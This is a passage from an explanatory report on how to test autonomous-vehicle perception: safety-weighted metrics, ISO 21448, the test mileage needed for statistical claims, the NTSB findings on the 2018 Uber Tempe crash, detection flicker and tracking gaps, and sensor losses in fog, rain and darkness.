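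Some of the same researchers have since built a simpler version, described in *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025). It drops the separate penalty for time, because late detection and a predicted collision tend to go together, and gives the most dangerous miss 16 times the weight of an ordinary one. At a simulated junction, the software kept missing a car approaching from the left. Over 28 frames, the safety score for objects fell from 0.74 to 0.04, while the F1 score, a standard measure that combines precision and recall, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93.

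A regulator still couldn't simply adopt one of these scores as a pass mark. Volk and colleagues call a score between 0.4 and 0.6 "good", while Gamerdinger and colleagues call it "bad", although both papers describe that range as a low probability of minor injuries.

Kaul and colleagues avoid abstract scores and express each error in physical units. For a missed object, they ask how hard the car would have to brake, which for something stationary at distance R is the stopping formula rearranged:

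a = v²/(2(R − v t))

At 65 mph with a half-second delay before braking, a car that recognises a stopped vehicle 75 metres away has to brake at about 7 metres per second squared to avoid hitting it. If it recognises the vehicle half a second later, at 60 metres, it has to brake at 9.2 metres per second squared, which is close to the limit on a dry road. False detections are measured by the total speed the car would lose unnecessarily. One phantom object that lasted 19 seconds would have slowed the car by about 26 km/h.

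By this measure, 65% to 93% of the errors they examined fell below their thresholds for concern. The rest also need careful interpretation. On one of their two datasets, about 90% of the missed cars that scored as critical were outside the self-driving car's path, and they scored that way because the filter doesn't account for lanes. They recommend the method for finding errors worth a closer look but advise against using it for safety certification.

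Their figures also show that one system can do much better than another on one kind of error and worse on the other. When detecting cars in that dataset, a system that combined cameras and lidar produced less than a tenth as much false braking as a lidar-only system, but its total for missed cars was about 30% higher. This comparison is a poor guide to which system is better, because all the systems ran at the same confidence cut-off, which doesn't suit them equally.

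The best evidence that weighted scores are better at predicting crashes comes from simulation. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared several metrics with the collision rate of simulated cars. Average precision had a correlation of 0.699 with the collision rate, while a score that also checks whether the software places the near side of an object too far away had a correlation of 0.925. This supports using weighted scores to choose between systems, but it doesn't establish what score is safe enough.

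A usable standard would probably set a required detection range for each kind of object in each set of conditions, with a maximum rate of misses inside that range and a maximum rate of false braking. It would also have to define a miss. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (Hoss, 2023) describes software that detects only the rear end of a truck. Common matching rules can count this as a missed truck plus a false detection, even though the rear end is the part that matters to the car behind. Testers also have to decide whether to count objects that the car's sensors cannot detect and which areas beside the road to ignore. A company that makes these choices after seeing its results could lower its reported miss rate without improving its software.

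### ISO 21448 and hazards without a broken part

Ford blamed its system's failure to detect cars on the limits of that generation of sensors. Carmakers have a standard for hazards of this kind, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which deals with unreasonable risk from a system that works as built but isn't good enough. The specification may be inadequate, for example because it doesn't require the car to recognise stationary vehicles at night, or the camera and software may miss those vehicles even though the specification includes them.

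SIS's Swedish edition of the standard, *Vägfordon — Säkerhet i den avsedda funktionaliteten*, leaves out the component faults covered by a separate standard, ISO 26262, but includes reasonably foreseeable misuse. Including misuse matters a great deal for a Level 2 feature, because a driver looking at a phone is foreseeable, so a developer who follows the standard can't assume perfect supervision.

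Engineers who apply ISO 21448 look for triggering conditions, circumstances that turn a weakness into a hazard. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) works through a small example in which a robot vehicle drives at 50 km/h towards a stationary object on a one-way road. The analysis starts with clear weather, dry asphalt and the assumption that the sensors reach further than the safe distance, then varies the conditions to find where the function fails. Fog can make the assumption false by shortening the sensors' reach, and ice by lengthening the stopping distance.

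ISO 21448 fits a release gate well, since its table of contents includes an evaluation of the remaining risk, a recommendation for release and a chapter on what to monitor once the cars are on the road. But it is a framework for making an argument, and the developer still has to choose the target, so two companies could both follow it and accept very different miss rates. The UN regulation on lane keeping is firmer. Under it, a single perception malfunction, without any part having failed, should not lead to a hazardous event, and the manufacturer has to satisfy the testing body that its design achieves this.

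### How many miles a claim needs

Suppose a company wants to claim fewer than one serious perception failure per 500,000 miles. Let F be the failure rate per mile. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − F)ⁿ, which for small F is very close to e^(−Fn). To make the claim with 95% confidence, the company needs a failure-free run so long that a car with failure rate F would manage it only 5% of the time:

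e^(−Fn) = 0.05, so Fn ≈ 3 and n ≈ 3/F

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a standard of one failure per 500,000 miles, it requires 1.5 million failure-free miles. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to about 2.4 million miles in total.

The calculation assumes that the test miles resemble the miles customers will drive, and that the software stays the same. It also applies to each set of conditions separately. A company that wants to make the same claim for dry days, wet days, dry nights and wet nights needs 1.5 million miles of each, or 6 million in total. If rain falls during 5% of its driving, it has to drive 30 million miles to collect 1.5 million in the rain, unless it seeks out bad weather.

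Good systems can also fail this test. A car that fails once per million miles does so half as often as the claim allows, but has only a 22% chance of completing 1.5 million miles without a failure. Even a car that fails a tenth as often as the claim allows would fail the test about a quarter of the time. A sensible developer would plan a longer test that allows a few failures, and would set the number allowed in advance.

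In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how much test driving it would take to compare self-driving cars with the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that the cars are no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release, at least for deaths and injuries.

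Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. Driverless fleets have since grown enough for researchers to compare Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. A new company still has too few miles for such a comparison, as does an established company entering conditions where its cars have hardly driven.

Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, gave a far more optimistic estimate: a few million miles would typically be enough to validate a target for fatal crashes, though Sweden would need 1.9 billion because its roads are so safe. If validation means showing that the cars are safer than US drivers, this is hard to reconcile with the rule of three, because cars exactly as deadly as human drivers would have about a 95% chance of covering 5 million miles without a death.

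Testing for less severe events takes far fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock put reported injuries at 77 per 100 million miles and reported crashes at 190, so the rule of three gives 3.9 million and 1.6 million failure-free miles, respectively. Perception errors are even more frequent, and a developer can count many of them in recordings.

### Mobileye's failure rate for perception

Mobileye proposes to measure perception separately from what it calls driving policy, the part of the system that decides what to do. Testers can agree on whether perception was wrong, since there either is a car ahead or there isn't, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a car should have yielded at a junction. Mobileye therefore wants regulators to define reasonable risk for driving policy, using formal rules about safe distances, and to set an acceptable mean time between failures for each part. For perception,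 it defines a failure as an error that inevitably leads to a crash.

It suggests matching human drivers as a starting point, and puts their rate at one failure per 500,000 miles. This is close to RAND's rate for reported crashes, which works out to one per 526,000 miles. But many of those crashes are minor. A car that fails to see a stopped vehicle at 65 mph will have a much worse crash than the average human driver's, so the same failure rate could mean more deaths. The target should be stricter, at least on freeways.

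The definition also doesn't fully separate sensing from driving policy, because whether a missed detection inevitably causes a crash depends partly on the car's speed, which driving policy sets. A miss that ends harmlessly because another driver swerves presumably doesn't count, though it is just as good a warning of unreliable sensing.

Mobileye splits perception into two channels, one using only cameras and the other using lidar and radar, to reach a very low failure rate without testing for it directly. It argues that the chance of missing a critical object is then the product of the chances for each channel. Suppose each channel has a dangerous miss in 1 of every 10,000 hours. If the misses are independent, both channels fail together in 1 of every 100 million hours (1/10,000 × 1/10,000). The company then only has to test each channel to the 1-in-10,000 rate, which by the rule of three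 takes 30,000 failure-free hours, instead of the 300 million needed to test the combined system directly.

But if 1% of each channel's failures are shared, both channels fail together in 1 of every million hours (1/10,000 × 1/100). That is about a hundred times as often as multiplying their failure rates would give, even though each channel still passes its own test.

The two channels could share some causes of error. Heavy fog weakens both cameras and lidar, and both channels might learn from examples with the same labelling mistakes. Mobileye also runs different algorithms within each channel, but they share that channel's sensors. In stop-sign simulations by Vassilev and colleagues, thick fog and low light hurt all five models in similar ways despite their different designs. All five used camera images, so the result is more relevant to backup algorithms than to lidar.

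To show that no more than 1% of camera failures are shared by the other channel, the rule of three requires the company to observe about 300 camera failures and find that the other channel detected the object every time. At one camera failure per 10,000 hours, that takes 3 million hours of ordinary driving, the same amount needed to show directly that the combined system fails less than once in a million hours. Testing the channels separately therefore saves much less driving if the company has to prove that their failures are independent rather than assume it. A developer can avoid some of this driving by provoking failures, for example by driving both channels at dark, stationary objects in fog on a closed track. Such a test can quickly reveal shared failures, but it provides weaker evidence of how often they happen on public roads.

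Two channels also help only if either one can make the car brake on its own. The Ford in Philadelphia had both camera and radar data and still did not brake. But if either channel can trigger braking, the car will brake for the false detections of both.

### Systems with no list of objects

A standard for missed objects assumes that the software produces a list of objects someone can check. Some end-to-end networks, which turn camera images directly into driving commands, may not produce one. Critics of perception standards can reasonably object that such a network has no separate perception to test, so the only fair measure is how well the whole car drives. They can add that a network might ignore a distant parked car because it doesn't matter, and still drive well.

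However, many recent end-to-end systems produce a list. Liao and colleagues describe a trend towards networks that train detection, tracking, prediction and planning together, with intermediate results that people can read. They used one such network, SparseDrive, to test whether better perception still helps. They changed only the part of the training that rewards good detection, giving more weight to errors on the side of an object nearest the car, and averaged the results over ten training runs.

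The share of planned paths that led to a collision fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, a reduction of nearly 30%. The standard detection score fell slightly, from 52.4% to 51.5%. So perception still mattered in an end-to-end system, and developers relying on the average detection score would have been misled. The test compared planned paths with recorded traffic, in which other road users can't react, so the 30% is not an estimate of crashes avoided on the road. SparseDrive was also built to show its detections, so a regulator can't use the experiment to decide what to do about a network that shows none.

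A tester can still assess a network of that kind by placing a dummy pedestrian or a stationary car on a track and recording where the test car starts to brake. The UN definition of detection range suits this test because it requires a control signal as well as recognition. If the car brakes late, the network may have detected the object late, or detected it earlier and delayed braking, but a car that starts braking too late to stop has failed either way. Testers would have to repeat the test for many objects, speeds and kinds of weather, and could never cover every combination.

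A developer could also add a separate output that lists objects for inspection only. That would help engineers find faults, but a correct list would not prove that the driving commands depend on it.

Whole-drive performance matters most, and nobody seriously proposes releasing a car based on its object list alone. But relying only on whole-drive performance requires a great deal of driving, which for deaths means the 275 million miles mentioned earlier. There is also some evidence that object-level measures remain informative. Hoss cites a study in which conventional counts of correct, missed and false detections predicted driving performance better than metrics based on the planner's response. A company can build a network whose perception nobody can inspect, but it then gives up the easiest evidence it could have offered, and a regulator would have good reason to ask for more track tests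 and more supervised miles before release.

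## Testing whether detection stays consistent over time

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was more than 100 metres away. But the software kept changing how it classified her, and with each change it ignored her previously recorded positions. The table condenses the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

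| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
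| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software could not calculate the woman's speed without her earlier positions, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When it kept the same label for her a little longer, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. It did not predict that she would be in front of the car until 1.5 seconds before impact, and even then it treated her as a stationary object and planned to steer around her.

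The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Uber's engineers had not allowed for people who cross outside a crosswalk, but the software could still predict such a crossing from a person's measured speed if it kept detecting them as a pedestrian. A stable label therefore mattered most for these crossings.

Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared. At 43 mph, or 19.2 metres per second, a car that brakes this hard needs 26 metres to stop. At a steady speed it would cover that distance in

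t = v/(2a) = 19.2/14 ≈ 1.4 seconds

The car had to start braking about 1.4 seconds before impact, even if the brakes reached full force at once. Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, which raised this to about 2 seconds. The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact.

The software then held back the brakes for another second. Uber had programmed this pause, known as action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car didn't alert her when the pause began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. By then it could not, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and began a plan to slow the car gently. The car was doing 39 mph just before impact.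 Full braking at Uber's own limit, starting 1.2 seconds before impact, would have cut the impact speed to roughly 17 mph, again ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force.

### What the NTSB blamed

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact and up about a second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

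It listed several contributing factors. Uber's inadequate safety culture had led it to assess risks and supervise its operators poorly, and to do too little about the complacency that automation encourages. The pedestrian, who was impaired by drugs, had crossed away from a crosswalk, and Arizona's transport department had not overseen the testing well enough.

That list does not include the changing labels. The NTSB reasoned that a system under development will have limitations and failures, so the risk depends on the safeguards around it. Uber had removed two of them. In autumn 2017 it cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's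 walk with its emergency braking on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, but the simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates how well the system would have worked.

This reasoning suits a test car with a paid operator. If customers will use the feature, or it has no operator, unstable labels should carry more weight in the release gate than they did in the finding of probable cause.

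After the investigation, the NTSB made six recommendations, none of which sets a standard for perception. It asked NHTSA to require safety self-assessments from anyone testing self-driving systems on public roads, and to evaluate those assessments. It asked Arizona to require applications that include a plan for handling crash risk and inattentive operators, and to have experts review the applications before granting a permit. It also asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to urge other states to do the same, and Uber to finish setting up its safety management system.

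Uber changed its software before it resumed testing in December 2018. The new version kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber removed the one-second pause, let braking force build up faster and let the car brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on.

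In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software labelled the woman a pedestrian at 88 metres and started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. But the engineers had already studied that crash, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

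Ordinary test driving had not led Uber to fix the problem. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Counting label changes in recordings of those encounters would probably have revealed the fault.

### Four measures of consistency

A tester can count four things for each object that the car approaches:

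- The longest gap in detection is the longest run of frames in which the software fails to report an object that is there.
- Label changes are the times when an object's label switches, for example from vehicle to bicycle. Testers often express them as a flip rate, the share of consecutive frames between which the label changes.
- Identity switches are the times when the tracker starts to treat the same object as a new one.
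- The delay to first stable detection runs from the moment an object comes within the required range until the software has held it, with one label and identity, for a set time such as half a second.

In Tempe, the system changed its label for the woman at least five times, plus several more times between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, and never stably detected her as a pedestrian. Each change restarted the track, which had the same effect as an identity switch. The longest gap in detection would still have looked harmless, and a detection rate that ignored labels would have looked excellent, because the system went on detecting her until the crash.

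Before they start counting, testers have to decide which gaps in detection and changes of label to count as errors. A person who walks behind a van disappears from every sensor, so testers shouldn't count that gap against the software. Some label changes also matter more than others. Mistaking a cyclist for a pedestrian may make no difference if the car brakes anyway, but a change from pedestrian to lamppost could be fatal.

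The way a metric is defined can also hide failures. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026), a study of traffic-sign recognition, calculates the flip rate only for tracks with at least five observations. This removes a lot of noise but could also exclude an object that the tracker keeps losing after three or four frames. Testers should therefore report identity switches and gaps alongside the flip rate.

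### The same detection rate with very different gaps

Suppose a camera system runs at 10 frames a second and detects the car ahead in 90% of frames. If every miss is independent of the others, a gap of at least k frames begins when a detection is followed by k misses, which has a probability of

0.9 × 0.1ᵏ

The chance of a five-frame gap in detection is 9 in a million per frame. At 10 frames a second, that is about one gap for every three hours that a car is in view.

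Real misses tend to come in runs, because the glare or awkward angle that caused one miss is usually still there a tenth of a second later. If each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, runs average ten frames. An overall detection rate of 90% then means one run per 100 frames on average, or one every 10 seconds. The chance that a run lasts at least k frames is 0.9ᵏ⁻¹, or 66% for five frames, so a gap of five or more frames happens about every 15 seconds.

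| Length of gap | Independent misses | Misses in runs averaging ten frames |
|---|---|---|
| 5 frames or more | Every 3 hours | Every 15 seconds |
| 9 frames or more | Every 3.5 years | Every 23 seconds |
| 14 frames or more | Every 350,000 years | Every 39 seconds |

Both systems detect the car in 90% of frames, and any score based on single images would rate them the same.

The last two rows correspond to a safety case for a car approaching a stopped vehicle. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) adapt this case from earlier work, assuming 10 frames a second and a speed of 40 km/h. The tracker loses the stopped vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. The 14 misses last 1.4 seconds, during which the car travels about 16 metres.

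Salvi and colleagues tested a publicly available detector on single street images. Allowing for sampling error, they estimated its miss rate at about 23% in the conditions where they would permit its use. They assumed a stopped car every 500 metres and, to be cautious, counted every missed car as a crash. This gives 0.00051 crashes per frame, or about one crash every three and a quarter minutes.

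Nobody could release such a system. But if misses at the same 23% rate were independent, the probability of 14 in a row would be roughly one in a billion. The true risk of a crash at each stopped car is somewhere between near certainty and almost nothing. Testers need video to narrow that range, because single images don't show how misses follow one another.

Video also includes difficult frames that curated images leave out. Mishra and colleagues tested three sign-recognition models on still images and then on the full recordings those images came from. Detection scores fell by 20 to 30 percentage points, and the model that scored best on stills dropped from 94% to 66%. The stills excluded frames with severe glare or motion blur, which presumably explains much of the drop, but a car on the road has to deal with those frames too.

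### How long a gap is too long

The longest tolerable gap in detection depends on how much distance the car has beyond what it needs to stop. Suppose a car at 65 mph first recognises a stopped vehicle at 100 metres and needs 75 metres to stop. It covers the spare 25 metres in 0.86 seconds, or eight full frames at 10 frames a second. If the tracker loses the vehicle during the gap and needs half a second to rebuild the track, the car can miss only three frames and still stop in time. Earlier detection or a lower speed would allow a longer gap.

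Testers should count approaches to an object, not frames, because the frames within one approach resemble each other. By the rule of three, they need 3,000 approaches without an intolerable gap in detection to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one approach in 1,000 contains one. A company could collect these approaches on a closed track or from recordings of ordinary traffic, in each set of conditions where it wants to release the feature.

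An early simulation study supports setting a limit on gaps in detection as well as on the detection rate. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, connected the driving software Apollo to a simulator and replaced its perception with artificial errors. In one test, the car followed another vehicle to a red light while that vehicle kept vanishing from the software's list of objects. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75%, then levelled off. The length of the longest gap had a much larger effect. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough.

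Another test reproduced the Tempe failure. The software detected a crossing pedestrian in every frame, but the tracker sometimes lost the link to the previous frame and treated the pedestrian as new. As the chance of losing the link approached 50%, the software could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, and the car did not brake despite the perfect detection rate.

Frequent short interruptions in tracking were fairly harmless when the vehicle ahead was always in the car's path, but dangerous when a pedestrian was about to enter that path. The test for releasing a feature should therefore probably be strictest about gaps in tracking stopped and slower vehicles, and about identity switches when tracking anyone who might cross.

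These results come from one old version of Apollo and from errors that Piazzoni and colleagues designed themselves, so the 75% figure cannot serve as a standard. The simulated car also performed badly when a pedestrian stood in the road, even with perfect perception. Piazzoni and colleagues attributed this to the car's decision-making, and no limit on gaps in detection would have fixed it.

### Trackers, smoothing and hysteresis

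When the detector briefly loses an object, a tracker can fill the gap by predicting the object's position from its last known position and speed. Keeping undetected objects for longer lets the tracker cover longer gaps, but it also keeps the car reacting to objects that have moved away. If an object turns or stops, the prediction gets worse with every frame.

Smoothing replaces the latest confidence score with a running average, so that one odd frame has little effect. Martinez-Sanchez, Maquiling and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles*, built a camera system that recognises road works in this way. If c is the confidence in the current frame, the new average A is

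Aₜ = 0.3cₜ + 0.7Aₜ₋₁

The average must rise to 0.70 before the system registers that the car has entered a work zone, and must fall to 0.45 before it registers that the car is leaving. This use of two thresholds, called hysteresis, prevents the result from repeatedly switching on and off when the average hovers around 0.70.

Averaging the confidence over several frames delays the system's reaction. If the confidence jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the average is 0.66 after three frames and 0.76 after four, so the system reacts in the fourth frame, about a quarter of a second later at 15 frames a second. If the confidence rises only to 0.8, the reaction takes six frames. If it stays at 0.69, the system never reacts.

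Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues added their remedies for false alarms one at a time. The basic detector raised 12.3 false alarms an hour. Adding a second model that checked the whole scene cut this to 7.8, adding hysteresis cut it to 5.1, and adding smoothing cut it to 4.2. Elsewhere they report 2.6 an hour for test data, so the exact benefit is uncertain. In the step-by-step figures, more than half of the improvement came from the second model, which brought in new information instead of averaging the old.

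The complete system detected 96.5% of work zones, but any overlap between its estimate and the real zone counted as a detection. Its estimate of when the car entered a work zone was off by an average of 4.7 seconds, early or late, and a car at 65 mph travels more than 130 metres in that time. Smoothing probably accounts for only a little of this error, since even people can disagree about where a work zone begins.

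The same system uses a stricter rule for speed-limit signs. It accepts a sign only after tracking it for at least 15 frames and reading the same limit in at least 80% of them. In about 35 minutes of driving past 39 signs, it recognised 21, raised one false alarm and never read the wrong speed. Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues attribute the 18 misses to unstable predictions in poor visibility, such as rain at night or heavy fog. The rule may be acceptable for signs, because a driver can watch for them and another sign often follows, but emergency braking should not wait for 15 frames of agreement about a pedestrian.

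Smoothing can also make a wrong label last longer. Mishra and colleagues built a system that stores the last five labels for each sign. It locks a label that appears at least three times with high enough average confidence, and changes it only when another label appears at least three times with clearly higher confidence. Locking cut the flip rate from 2.23% to 0.69% and raised accuracy from 65% to 75%.

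They also tried a version that locked the first label to reach high confidence, without counting how often it had appeared. Its labels stayed the same from one frame to the next 98.76% of the time, but only 62.64% of signs had the right label, compared with 64.75% with no memory at all. A very consistent system can therefore be slightly less accurate than one with no memory, which is a good reason never to use consistency alone as a pass mark.

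The remedy doesn't always work on other software. When Mishra and colleagues added their tracking, filtering and locking to a competing model, its accuracy fell from 72.90% to 66.98%. Among other problems, the tracker withheld 7.4% of that model's detections, mostly faint ones in tracks it had not yet confirmed. Faint detections are often the earliest, so a developer who adds a stabiliser to reduce flicker should then remeasure the delay to first stable detection.

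One way to limit the damage is to smooth the label over time but let the car start braking for a solid object in its lane before the label is stable.

### Checking for flicker on the road

A car can also check for inconsistent detections while it drives. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues survey such checks in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024). They describe safety monitors as simple components that look for violations of a safety rule and trigger a response. A neural network can be wrong with high confidence, so its confidence scores are not enough to reveal its failures.

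A simple monitor could count how often an object's label changes. In Tempe, the label alternated several times from 3.8 to 2.7 seconds before impact, and the car was still about 50 metres from the pedestrian at the end of that period. A rule that slowed the car whenever a nearby object's label changed three times in a second might well have prevented the crash. It would also have slowed the car for many harmless signs and bushes, and Uber would have had to count those cases before choosing how many changes should trigger the rule.

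A more elaborate check looks for pedestrians the detector found and then lost. *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection* (Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues, 2024) describes a recorded drive in which the detector first found a pedestrian 2.5 seconds before a possible collision and lost them about a quarter of a second later. The method uses the pedestrian's positions in recent frames to work out where that person should be now, then measures how the pixels in that area are moving. An abrupt change in the motion suggests that the detector may have missed someone.

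The method separated correct detections from dangerous misses for most pedestrians close to the car. But it needs at least two earlier detections, so it can't help with a pedestrian the detector has never found. An abrupt change can also mean that the pedestrian has walked behind something. Slowing down is often sensible in that case, even though the car can no longer detect the person.

A drawback of monitors is that they sometimes intervene needlessly. Salvi and colleagues compared several monitors that try to predict misses from the weather, the light and the image quality. One based on a neural network caught about 85% of the dangerous misses but raised a false alarm in 77% of all images. Their own monitor raised false alarms in only 3% but caught none of the dangerous misses. The percentages are rough because only about a dozen images in the comparison contained a dangerous miss, but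 neither monitor would be much use in a car.

The vehicle also needs a safe way to respond when a monitor raises an alarm. Slowing down is usually best on a city street, but it can create a new hazard on a freeway. A Level 2 feature that hands control back to an inattentive driver may also make things worse. A company that relies on a monitor to pass a release gate should have to test the whole response, including how often false alarms trigger it.

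### Braking for nothing

Uber had reason to fear false alarms. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Teslas that slowed sharply on clear roads, a problem people had started to call phantom braking. The inquiry covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. It examined adaptive cruise control, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, but not automatic emergency braking, which works separately.

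NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026, describes a typical complaint in which a car at highway speed lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, with nothing ahead of it in its lane. Many drivers reported sunny weather and shadows on the road. Drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA received 1,182 complaints and Tesla had 25,731 reports, but neither had a record of a crash or an injury.

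NHTSA closed the inquiry without requiring any action from Tesla. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported that the agency did so because the demonstrated hazard to drivers was low. The cars had stayed in their lanes, and the braking had not brought following cars close enough to cause a collision. This is plausible for the typical case. If a car loses 15 mph over two seconds, a following car that doesn't react at all gets about 7 metres closer. NHTSA added that closing the inquiry does not mean it found the cars free of safety defects.

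NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in 2026 before it closed its inquiry. Tesla had released software updates aimed at unexplained braking in February and March 2022, and they may well have worked. But complaints are a poor measure of that. NHTSA noticed that they rose around a recall, press coverage and the opening of the inquiry, and they could also fall because owners got used to the braking or stopped using the feature. Counting unexplained braking per thousand miles in the cars' own data would be much better evidence.

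Some of Tesla's data matched the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Changing sensors can thus bring back errors that a company had under control, so the company should probably repeat the feature's tests for consistency and false braking after such a change.

More smoothing might not have stopped phantom braking. Smoothing works well against errors that last a single frame. If phantom objects appeared independently in 1% of frames, three in a row would occur only about once every 28 hours at 10 frames a second. But a shadow on the road stays there as the car approaches, and software that mistakes it for an obstacle in one frame may do so in the next ten. Waiting for more frames before braking would then delay the response to real obstacles and still let many false ones through.

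False braking can be more dangerous than these two cases suggest. A full emergency stop with a truck close behind is far more dangerous than losing 15 mph, and a driverless taxi has nobody to press the accelerator. Still, the cases suggest that a car should be able to brake partially while it checks a hazard.

Suppose a car travelling at 43 mph takes one second to confirm an obstacle and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If it does nothing during that second, it needs 19 metres more to stop than if it had braked hard at once. If it brakes gently during that second, at 3 metres per second squared, it needs only about 10 metres more. A false alarm would slow the car by about 7 mph, less than the typical speed drop described in the Tesla complaints.

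## Testing in glare, fog, rain and darkness

Long gaps in detection often occur because glare, fog, rain or darkness weakens or distorts the light and radio waves that reach a car's sensors. Software that reliably follows a pedestrian on a clear afternoon may lose the same pedestrian when the sun is low ahead. Cameras, lidar and radar have different weaknesses.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
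|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun ahead | Part of the image washes out | Sunlight adds some noise | No real effect |
| Darkness | Less light, so more noise and blur | No loss | No loss |
| Fog, smoke, dust | Distant objects lose contrast | Pulses weaken in both directions | Very little loss |
| Heavy rain | Drops blur the view and lower contrast | Drops scatter pulses, and wet surfaces return less light | Some loss, and echoes from the rain itself |

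### How much range a car loses

Fog scatters light, so distant objects fade into a grey background. Meteorologists often define visibility as the distance at which an object keeps only 5% of its contrast. If V is that distance, the share of contrast left at distance d is about

e^(−3d/V)

In fog with 100 metres of visibility, a stopped car keeps 22% of its contrast at 50 metres and 11% at 75 metres. Software that needs a fifth of the normal contrast would detect it at about 54 metres. At 65 mph, a car needs 75 metres to stop on a dry road and 135 metres on a wet one, so a car relying on this software would have to drive much slower to stop in time.

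Lidar does no better, because its light crosses the fog twice. By the same formula, a lidar that can just detect an object at 200 metres in clear air can detect it at only about 48 metres in this fog. A much stronger lidar, with a clear-air range of 400 metres, would reach about 62 metres. A lidar's advertised range is therefore a poor guide to its range in fog. Droplets close to the car also reflect some of the light, and this reflection can look like an object.

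Car radar usually has a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet, so fog hardly affects it. Raindrops are much closer in size to the wavelength, so they weaken the signal more. Rain of 25 millimetres an hour removes about 40% of the echo from an object 100 metres away, according to the formulas radio engineers use. This shortens the radar's range by only about an eighth, because the echo grows much stronger as an object gets slightly closer. A film of water or ice over the radar can do more harm.

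At night, a pedestrian 80 metres away gets about a quarter as much light from the headlamps as one at 40 metres. The camera can compensate with a longer exposure, but a car at 65 mph moves almost a metre in a thirtieth of a second, which blurs nearby objects. Glare has no simple formula because it depends on the height of the sun, the lens and the dirt on the windscreen. The same road can be easy to see in one direction and almost invisible in the other.

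These calculations give only a rough idea of the losses. Software trained mostly on clear days may do much worse, so a developer has to measure the whole system.

### What combining sensors repairs

A car with cameras, lidar and radar has at least one sensor with good range in every condition in the table. Lidar makes up for much of what a camera loses in the dark, and radar can detect a vehicle through fog too thick for either cameras or lidar.

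The Ford in Philadelphia had radar as well as a camera, but it still didn't brake. Adding a sensor helps only if the software correctly determines when to rely on it.

Suppose 1 in 100 stationary radar echoes comes from a real obstacle in the lane, and the rest come from bridges and signs. In clear air, the camera misses only 1% of such obstacles. If the radar detects something and the camera doesn't, the chance that it is a real obstacle is about 1 in 10,000, so the car can sensibly ignore it. In thick fog, the camera misses 90% of obstacles, so the chance rises to about 1 in 110, and the car should at least slow down. Software that gives the camera the same weight in both cases will treat the lack of a camera detection as evidence of a clear road even when the camera can hardly see the road.

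A car with several sensors still has to recognise bad visibility, if only to decide which sensor to trust, but it can compare them to do so. If the radar is following a truck that the camera can't detect, something is probably wrong with the camera's view. A car with only cameras has to work this out from the images.

### Building a test grid

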